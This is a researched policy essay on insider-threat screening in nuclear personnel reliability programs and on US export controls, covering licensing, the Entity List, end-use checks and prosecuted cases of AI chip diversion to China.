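Bunn and Sagan write that in every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known, an insider stole the material or helped. Yet managers of nuclear sites often doubt that it could happen at their own. Diamond mines and casinos expect some employees to steal. But organizations that select staff carefully, such as intelligence agencies, tend to praise their employees' loyalty to keep up morale, and their leaders come to believe the praise. Careful vetting can therefore make managers less alert to threats from the people who passed it.

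Managers also easily assume that people they like are honest. The engineer Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, longtime employee at a Russian nuclear site when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Guards are trusted in the same way, but one database that Bunn and Sagan cite attributes 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites to guards.

Bunn and Sagan's most dramatic example of misplaced trust is the assassination of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, in 1984. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, security officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, saying it would undermine her claim to be secular. Two of the guards, one a personal favorite, shot her that October. They conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for personal or political reasons. The example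 is less clear than they suggest, because the officials proposed moving guards because of their religion, and nearly all of those guards were presumably loyal.

Fort Hood is a better example of a warning that people ignored. In November 2009, the Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at the base in Texas. For years he had openly defended suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors. The FBI knew he had been writing to a suspected terrorist abroad.

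Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody removed Hasan. The removal procedure was slow and cumbersome, and would have meant a lot of trouble for any officer who started it. The Army also wanted to keep psychiatrists. It was short of mid-ranking officers, and supervisors were under pressure not to give poor ratings, so every formal evaluation of Hasan was positive. More detailed notes were kept only in local files, which the Army destroyed when an officer moved to a new post, so each new supervisor would have seen a clean record.

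Staff shortages had the same effect in the nuclear forces. In 1969, an Air Force major admitted keeping three men on nuclear security duty although he knew they had psychiatric problems. He told a hearing that he did not have enough people, according to Abrams. The officer who decides whether someone is reliable is usually also the one who has to fill the shift if that person is removed.

Bunn and Sagan set out to collect bad cases, so their guide cannot show how often colleagues do speak up. The yearly removals suggest that commanders act on quite a lot of information. In the failures, though, somebody nearby usually knew something and either kept quiet or told a person who had reasons not to act. Letting people report to someone who does not need the suspect's labor might solve this in a way that training them to spot warning signs does not. The civilian rule partly does this by requiring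 whoever receives a report to pass it promptly to the reviewing official, who must then reassess the person's access.

### Do people hide problems they could have treated?

Reliability programs require people to disclose information that could make them lose their jobs. A pilot, guard or technician with mild depression may reasonably decide it is safest to avoid the doctor. If many do so, this requirement makes the workforce less reliable, because untreated depression is generally worse than treated depression.

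The incentive to hide health problems is clear, and Bruce Ivins did leave his psychiatric history off his medical forms, but one case doesn't show how common this is. The best data come from aviation, where pilots also need medical approval to work. In 2022, William Hoffman and colleagues published a survey of 3,765 pilots, 56% of whom said they had avoided health care for fear of losing their medical certificate. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and nuclear workers face different rules. Even if the rate among nuclear workers were a quarter as high, roughly one in seven would have avoided care.

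Some of the rules give people unnecessary reason to hide their past. The military program bars anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, so a recruit who took LSD once at 17 has to lie about it to have a chance at a career there. The Energy Department instead requires five years without hallucinogens or flashbacks and a record of acceptable behavior. A recruit who took LSD once six years ago can admit it and still qualify.

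Other rules are meant to make honesty safer. The Energy Department protects pay during a temporary removal and says its medical standards are supposed to promote early treatment and rehabilitation. The Department of Defense lets commanders discount past emotional trouble if a professional thinks it is under control, or if it followed a death or divorce and has passed. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder can apply to return after intensive treatment and a year of aftercare. A victim of sexual assault can report it confidentially. If the assault affects her work, medical staff can recommend a suspension without telling her commander why.

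These provisions reduce the risk a worker takes by being honest, but they don't remove it. She still has to trust that a temporary removal will be temporary, and she knows that officials must resolve doubts against her. The criticism is probably right, though nobody can say how large the problem is without asking nuclear workers anonymously. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it demanded medical disclosures from a customer's employees, assuming it had the right to do so.

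### Does paperwork displace judgment?

By 2012 the Air Force had more than 12,000 people in the Personnel Reliability Program. *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) reports that commanders, medical staff and others on its bases spent nearly 38,000 hours running the program that year. Airmen complained about the administrative burden in an internal review in 2012, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, drew attention to it in 2013.

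The total comes to little more than three hours per person per year, which is not excessive for people who work with nuclear weapons. The complaint makes more sense as one about how those hours were used. Headquarters and lower commands had each added their own guidance, and a commander who spends the three hours proving that he followed every instruction has less time to talk to the airman.

In response, the Air Force rewrote its manual. It set one standard for the whole service, ended the need for extra guidance below headquarters, and stressed that the decision belonged to commanders. The Defense Department's own manual now forbids subordinate organizations to add requirements. The Air Force revised its rules again in April 2024. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* says the aim was to simplify the process so certifying officials could decide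 more efficiently, and invites commanders to report any instruction that gets in their way.

By giving officials more discretion, the reforms also make it easier for them to keep a valued but worrying subordinate, as the major did in 1969. And the paperwork on Hasan failed because it held too little information, not because there were too many forms. His supervisors filled in yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, while the notes that described his behavior were never passed on. A single page in plain language, which each supervisor had to read and pass on to the next, would have been less work than many of the forms and far more useful.

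In 1986 Abrams asked for a medical examination for every candidate, a standard psychological test, and regular reviews by outside professionals, all of which would have added work. The Energy Department's current rules require the examination, the test and a review every year, although its own site staff conduct them. The Defense Department still lets medical staff approve a candidate from the records alone if those records are adequate. It has cut paperwork but has not adopted the checks most likely to reveal something that neither the candidate nor the commander wants to mention.

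## How export controls check the buyer and the intended use

US officials deciding whether a company in Shanghai may buy sensitive equipment judge it from a distance, mostly from documents. A nuclear employer can interview a worker, read her medical records and watch her for years, but these officials can do almost none of this.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other military items.

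### From classification to a license

Suppose a US manufacturer wants to sell a 100-liter fermenter to a vaccine company in China. The company could use it to grow viruses for vaccines, but someone else could use it to grow them for a weapon. The manufacturer first classifies the fermenter by finding it on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code and the reasons for controlling it. The list includes fermenters of 20 liters or more because they could help make biological weapons, and a chart shows that items controlled for that reason need a license for export to China. Most ordinary goods are not on the list and need no license unless the buyer, the country or the use is restricted.

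A manufacturer can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify an item, or ask whether it would be likely to get a license. Under *Part 748*, the bureau's rules on applications, a favorable answer does not bind BIS to grant the license later. A January 2025 rule put the weights of the largest unpublished AI models on the control list, and a developer can use the classification procedure to ask BIS to confirm that its model was trained with too little computing power to be covered. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and planned to rescind it, but the classification procedure was still in the regulations a year later.

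The exporter normally applies for the license, not the buyer. The application must list the names and addresses of everyone involved in the sale, including middlemen and the final user. If the exporter is unsure whether someone counts as a party to the sale, it should name them anyway and explain their role.

BIS then sends the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. This gives officials who worry about weapons a way to challenge officials who also want to help US companies sell abroad.

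The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, against a legal benchmark of 90, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that it had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that GAO also wanted BIS to communicate better with the other departments about licenses.

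A license can carry conditions. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of some advanced AI chips to China case by case. The exporter must ensure that nobody will use the chips for military, intelligence or weapons purposes and confirm that no barred user will get access, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The access condition is hard to meet because a data center can rent out its chips to customers the exporter has never met.

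### The buyer's promise and the seller's duty

The vaccine company also has to explain how it will use the fermenter. For many licensed sales to China, generally those worth more than $50,000, the exporter must have the buyer obtain an End-User Statement from China's commerce ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. In most other countries, the buyer and the final recipient sign a statement themselves, describing the intended use and promising not to pass the item on in violation of US rules.

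A buyer's signed statement of intended use is useful even though dishonest buyers will sign it too, because it gives officials a specific claim to check later and makes it harder for a buyer who breaks the promise to plead ignorance.

Exporters must also investigate warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. A buyer may refuse to say what the item is for, offer cash for expensive equipment, or turn down the installation and training that customers usually want. The item may also make no sense for the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. The exporter must resolve any red flags before shipping, and cannot protect itself by avoiding questions, because the regulations treat willful ignorance as knowledge.

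Without red flags, however, the exporter generally has no duty to investigate what the customer says. A front company with a plausible website and a sensible order may therefore get through. The exporter's sales staff also have a reason not to look too hard, because they lose their commission if the sale falls through.

### The Entity List and the Unverified List

Before a sale, exporters check the buyer's name against several government lists. One of these, the Entity List, names foreign organizations and people that the government has reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. The government doesn't need a conviction to list them. Exporters need a license to send a listed party many items that other buyers could receive without one,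 and each entry states how strictly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications.

A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). So a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others vote to remove it.

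The effect of a listing depends heavily on who is in office. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses, roughly 44 a month, for sales to listed companies, mostly the Chinese technology companies SMIC and Huawei. In the last nine months of 2025, BIS granted 16 new licenses, fewer than two a month. BIS calls the earlier practice "rubber-stamping", but its report doesn't include how many applications each administration refused, so the number of approvals alone doesn't show that the earlier reviews were careless.

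The Unverified List names buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm because it could not complete a check. Exporters cannot supply them under license exceptions, which waive the license requirement for certain sales. Even when a sale needs no license, the exporter must first get a signed statement from the buyer and must file an electronic record of any physical shipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The list is a sensible middle course when officials have no particular reason to accuse the buyer.

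### Companies that a listed company owns

For years, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company's branches in the same country but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS named those too. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary and order through it until BIS noticed and listed it too.

On September 29, 2025, BIS adopted the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. Two listed companies with 25% each were enough. Indirect ownership counted too. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the rule covered the third, although the listed company's indirect share of it was only a quarter.

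A smaller stake, or shared board members, counted as a red flag. An exporter that knew a listed company was among the owners but could not determine its share had to resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception. Exporters were liable for illegal shipments even if they had made an honest mistake. The rule made evasion harder, but exporters could no longer rely on searching a list of names and had to investigate ownership, including in countries where companies can easily hide it.

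The rule was in force for six weeks before its suspension began on November 10, 2025. The White House had announced the one-year suspension after trade talks with China, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. On the day BIS published the extension, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US organizations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

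As of December 2026, the Entity List again does not automatically cover a separate subsidiary. BIS called this arrangement inadequate for national security when it adopted the affiliates rule, and nothing in the extension suggests that it has changed its view. The rule now appears to serve as leverage in negotiations.

Rules on advanced chips partly fill the gap. Exporters need a license to supply these chips to companies headquartered in China, even at offices or data centers in other countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. Moving the order to a Singapore subsidiary therefore does not avoid the requirement.

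### Visiting the buyer

BIS can carry out an end-use check before deciding on a license (a pre-license check) or after the goods arrive (a post-shipment verification). Analysts use shipping records, license records and intelligence reports to choose whom to check. An export control officer, usually posted at a US embassy or consulate, then arranges a visit.

Before shipment, the officer checks whether the company exists, does the work it describes and has a plausible need for the item. After shipment, the officer asks to see the item and how the company is using it, and compares both with the license and shipping papers. BIS rates the check unfavorable if there are signs of misuse or diversion, unverified if the officer could not complete it, and favorable otherwise.

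In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 were pre-license checks, fewer than one for every 500 license applications. BIS therefore decides nearly every application without first visiting the buyer. If a later visit reveals a mistake, the buyer already has the goods.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) gives results for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS told the auditors that the nearly 20% of checks without a favorable rating showed that its checks were effective.

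They found some problems, but in most of that 20% BIS could not reach a conclusion. Analysts chose these shipments because they looked risky, so the results do not show how often ordinary buyers divert goods. BIS could estimate that by also visiting a small random sample of buyers.

The auditors found that analysts chose shipments inconsistently. One looked at transactions up to 12 months old, and another went back five years. Most analysts did not know about or use the official guidelines for choosing targets. Of the 157 files the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system.

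BIS is supposed to put every unverified buyer on an internal watch list, so that the buyer's next license application gets extra scrutiny. It had not added 15 of the 94, and it was more than a year late in adding another 23.

BIS replied that it had only 11 export control officers abroad in those years. It also said that comparing its checks with all US exports was misleading because most exports are harmless or outside its authority. Both points are fair, but neither explains why staff did not follow up on the checks they had completed.

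### Why China's consent matters

In June, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | US exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications BIS approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
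| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

Approved checks were not always carried out. Of these 642 cases, 99 were still open long after they should have been closed. In 23 of them nobody had carried out the check, and in most of the others an officer had made the visit but an analyst had not submitted a rating. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because BIS's software could not send reminders about overdue cases. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

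US officers need China's permission to enter a Chinese company's premises. In April 2004, the two countries exchanged letters on procedures for end-use visits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later said the understanding had made exports easier. But China can still delay a visit or refuse to arrange it, whether or not the company has done anything wrong.

Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* noted that BIS added 31 parties to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy, all in China.

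The policy can punish an honest company for its government's decision, but it also gives the company a reason to press that government to allow the visit. Approved verifications nearly quadrupled in fiscal year 2023, which began just before the policy was announced. The policy probably helped, although China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that year. In August 2023, US officials were still setting out what they expected from checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023).

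### Blue Lantern

The State Department's Blue Lantern program checks foreign buyers of US military items. In fiscal year 2025, it closed more than 350 cases and rated 27% unfavorable, down from more than a third the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

Blue Lantern's unfavorable rate is not directly comparable with the 6% for BIS's Russia-related checks, because Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavorable, while BIS normally calls it unverified. Refusals contributed to 55 of Blue Lantern's unfavorable findings in 2025, more than half. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. The closest BIS figure is its combined rate of nearly 20%, though the two programs oversee different goods and both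 choose cases that look risky.

A long watch list also creates a lot of work. Blue Lantern's has about 295,000 entries, and in 2025 the State Department reviewed 173,514 possible name matches. It opened a little over 390 checks that year, so most matches evidently did not lead to a visit.

### Approving a trusted recipient once

A chip factory may need thousands of controlled parts a year, and officials learn little new about the factory by reviewing each order separately. In 2007, BIS created the Validated End-User program, which lets an approved company receive specified items at specified sites without a license for each sale.

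Applicants go through a more thorough review than ordinary buyers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule for the program, officials consider the company's record of civilian work, its compliance with US export controls, its ability to follow the program's rules and its relationships with other companies. They also consider whether to visit the company before approving it. The company must agree to later inspections. It may use the items only at its own sites or others it effectively controls, unless the bureau authorizes a transfer, and it must promptly report any material change in the information it gave.

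A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State has 30 days to decide after receiving a complete application. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to approve a company but can remove one by majority vote. These rules are the reverse of those for the Entity List but are just as cautious, because one doubtful department can block a company from becoming trusted. A company that is refused this status can still apply for ordinary licenses, so a wrongful refusal delays its access rather than ruling it out.

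In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its validated end user program to data centers (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). Less than a year later, it decided to remove Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese chip businesses and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) from the program, effective at the end of 2025. BIS did not accuse them of misusing anything in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). In its annual report, BIS calls the earlier arrangement a loophole that let chipmaking equipment reach foreign-owned factories in China without licenses.

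BIS expected the three removals to produce another 1,000 license applications a year, about 3% of its total workload. The government then avoided some of that work by approving licenses that cover Samsung's and SK hynix's equipment shipments for all of 2026. The news broke the day before the two companies lost their status, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*. An annual license still spares officials from reviewing every order, but unlike Validated End-User status, it expires unless they renew it.

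### Showing technology to a foreign national

An export can happen without anything leaving the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the regulations treat this as an export to China. BIS calls it a deemed export, and the employer needs a license if sending the same technology or source code to China would require one.

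The rule does not apply to US citizens, lawful permanent residents or people with refugee or asylum status. For everyone else, BIS looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A scientist born in Iran who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. This makes the rule easy to apply, but nationality is weak evidence of what someone will do with technology. Most foreign engineers are harmless, and a US citizen can sell secrets without triggering the rule.

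The license requirement depends on whether a foreign national would learn the controlled technology. A foreign technician can usually operate a controlled machine without a license if doing so does not reveal how to make it. Published information is exempt, as is most basic research that a university intends to publish. When employers apply for certain work visas, they must state whether the worker will need a deemed-export license, so at least some consider the question before the person arrives.

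### Letters to one company

Changing the regulations takes time, and publishing a new rule alerts buyers. BIS can instead tell a company by letter that it now needs a license for a particular product, destination or customer. Exporters call these "is informed" letters, after the wording in the regulations. They take effect without public notice, and outsiders may learn of one only if the recipient discloses it.

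In August 2022, the government told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed licenses to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia disclosed the requirement to investors, and BIS published general rules on such chips that October. Nvidia later designed a less powerful chip, the H20, to comply with updated rules, but in April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a license too. In June 2026, the government singled out another company, Anthropic, with an order on its models.

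A letter lets officials act within days on intelligence they cannot publish, but it binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with a similar product can lawfully keep selling until it also gets a letter or BIS writes a general rule, so a buyer that the first company turns away has good reason to try the competitor.

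## How restricted goods were diverted after approval

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Between August 2025 and October 2026, federal prosecutors announced at least six cases against people they accused of sending, or trying to send, such chips there without a license. The goods usually went through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Exporters did not need a license for those countries at the time, so in most of these cases the seller alone had approved the buyer, relying largely on documents.

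| Company | Goods | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, a server manufacturer (not itself charged) | Servers worth about $510 million, allegedly diverted within a few weeks | Three people charged, one of whom has pleaded guilty |
| EarthMade Computer, California | Servers worth more than $300 million | Owner charged |
| Hao Global, Texas | Chips worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two other people charged |
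| ALX Solutions, California | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 chips exported, two further shipments stopped | Four people charged |

In the sixth case, the defendants allegedly planned to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

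### Super Micro's dummy servers

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Willy Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, with papers stating that it would use them itself, and then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

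In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock and counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled the storage sites with non-working replicas because the real servers had already left. That December, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun helping to prepare some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection and swapping serial-number stickers. He then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

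Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the Taiwan manager is still at large.

If the indictment is right, an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found little. Switching on a few servers and having them run a test gives better evidence. If every server in a warehouse is a fake, testing one is enough. If half are fakes and the inspector picks five at random, the chance that all five are real is about 3%.

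The visits also came late, with the Commerce inspection taking place about seven months after the shipments in April and May. The auditors were checking a sale that a member of their own company's board had allegedly arranged. Gerut (2026) noted that Super Micro had violated export-control rules before, which might have been a reason to use outside auditors.

### Buyers with no obvious use for the chips

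The buyers in the smaller cases should have been easier to spot. Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The indictment alleges that it bought Nvidia chips and exported 400 of them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Before the first order, a salesperson could have asked why a realty company would be sending chips to those countries, as the local US attorney later did publicly (FOX 13 News, *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*).

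Janford's alleged supplier, though, was one of the four people charged. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. Nvidia or its partners had presumably vetted that distributor, but their approval was of little use if he was willing to sell to a sham company.

Hao Global's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. He and others had falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the US attorney as calling the company a shell with virtually no assets. Yet Hsu paid a North Carolina supplier $53 million for chips, according to Covering Katy, a local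 news site. Two other men face charges in the same investigation. Prosecutors allege that one of them obtained chips through straw buyers who said the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that required no license.

Sales inside the United States are a weak point because no export has happened yet. When a supplier in North Carolina sells to a company in Texas, the supplier doesn't apply for an export license, and the Texan company decides what to write on the export papers. The supplier has checked the Texan company at most, and nobody independent has checked the buyer overseas.

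ALX Solutions was founded shortly after the 2022 controls took effect and sent its shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Washington Times (2025). One 2023 invoice was for $28.4 million of goods for a customer in Singapore. Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports* reported from court papers that a US official later found the customer did not exist at the address given, which someone could have checked before the shipment.

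The payments were often better evidence of who the real customer was than the paperwork. ALX's money came from Hong Kong and mainland China rather than from its supposed customers. Prosecutors traced $3.89 million from China to the Janford group and more than $50 million to Hao Global. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies do not normally pay for the goods they carry. But these payments went to the intermediaries, so the manufacturers may never have seen them. A seller is much more likely to learn who the real customer is if it asks the reseller for proof of who is paying for the order.

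When the Justice Department announced the Janford, Hao Global and Super Micro cases, it did not say how investigators first learned of the schemes. It is therefore hard to judge whether any routine check exposed them or the government depended on informants and luck.

### How many chips reach China

Dennis adds up four of the cases and gets roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers. The sum is a poor guide even to those four, because it includes the full $160 million for Hao Global, although prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million worth of its chips reached China, and it counts Janford by the money it received. It also leaves out undiscovered schemes.

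In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because nobody keeps an official count and they had to combine scattered evidence with their own judgment.

The EarthMade charges suggest the bottom of the range is too low. In one alleged transaction, the company's owner ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, which would contain some 8,500 chips if each held eight, as is common. The scheme allegedly ran from 2023 to 2024, so if the charges are accurate, one small California company could account for a large part of the low estimate.

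The Financial Times concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted processors had reached China in the three months after the US tightened its controls that spring. Its reporters counted only the deals they could find by examining sales contracts and company filings and interviewing people involved in the trade. The Super Micro indictment, which came eight months later, makes the estimate more believable because it alleges that one group moved half that amount in a few weeks, though the two figures may partly count the same servers.

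Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. The alleged $510 million shipments were going out at about that time. Huang may well have believed what he said, because a manufacturer whose buyers lie to it has little evidence of diversion unless it looks for it.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, one of its newer chips, had been diverted to China.

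### Western parts in Russian weapons

Russia's weapons show that diversion isn't limited to goods as new and valuable as AI chips. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems recovered in Ukraine and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most of them made by US companies.

That finding alone doesn't show that export controls failed. Only about 80 of the 450 kinds were subject to US controls, and Russia had bought many of the parts before its full-scale invasion, when the rules were looser. Later trade data is stronger evidence of failure. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods that matter on the battlefield were only about 10% lower than before the sanctions. Much of this trade went through companies in China, Hong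 Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Many of these parts are ordinary microchips that cost a few dollars and are also used in washing machines and cars. Manufacturers sell them by the million to distributors, who resell them to other distributors. Tracking each one would cost more than the part is worth, but that reason for not tracking does not apply to a $280,000 server.

### Too few officers, and sellers who profit

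The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few export control officers abroad. Grunewald and Fist reported that just one covered Southeast Asia, the region through which most of the alleged chip shipments passed. More visits in China and Hong Kong would not have helped with these cases, because the export papers listed other destinations.

In December 2024, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how BIS enforced chip controls against Russia. The subcommittee said BIS had too little money, used outdated technology, and relied too heavily on companies to police themselves. It called for larger fines and more funding.

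Funding more officers would allow more visits, and earlier ones, but it would not solve every problem. When the government sent someone to inspect the Super Micro servers, the defendants allegedly knew far enough ahead to prepare the warehouse. BIS would learn more from a modest number of unannounced visits by people able to test the hardware than from many scheduled ones, though it would need the host government's consent.

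Sellers lose money by refusing a suspicious order, so the penalty for approving one has to outweigh the gain from the sale. For a shell company it may not, since a shell with no assets cannot pay a fine. Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Even if a court imposed that maximum and also took back the gain, a company that cared only about money would come out ahead on average, ignoring its other costs, as long as its chance of being caught was below one in three.

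Prison is a stronger deterrent for the people involved. Violating the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, but actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

A company can also change whom its compliance staff answer to. In November 2026, Nvidia's board created an export control committee, and the company's security and trade compliance teams now report directly to it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026). The change followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected, but not convicted, of diverting Nvidia's chips. Compliance staff who report to the board can more easily refuse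 a big customer over the sales department's objections, although at Super Micro one of the people accused of deceiving the compliance team was on the board.

### Are leaky controls worth having?

Defenders of the controls can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the controls work. Smugglers have to pay middlemen, ship goods by roundabout routes and lose some of them to seizure, and these costs raise the price. BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, found that between 2021 and 2024 the prices of controlled goods exported from China to Russia rose by 87% on average, compared with 9% for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. A country that can still get the goods it wants may therefore get much less for its money.

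Delaying a buyer also helps, particularly in AI. A company needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, so cutting its supply by half slows it down even if the other half arrives. The same isn't true of a pathogen, because a thief who gets one vial can grow more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had no obvious reason to praise US policy, but he said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

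Enforcement also looks more effective in some of the cases on closer examination. About two-thirds of the chips, by value, that Hao Global bought or tried to buy never reached China, and agents stopped two of the Janford group's four shipments. But investigators caught these schemes, and the ones they missed presumably got more of their goods through.

Opponents of the controls argue that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and cost US companies the revenue that pays for research. Both effects would grow over time, while the benefit of a delay shrinks as Chinese chips improve. The smuggling figures can't settle that dispute, but they suggest that raising a buyer's costs is a more realistic aim than preventing all evasion, at least when the buyer needs large quantities.

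### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to confirm the location of advanced AI chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips themselves as possible methods in the draft.

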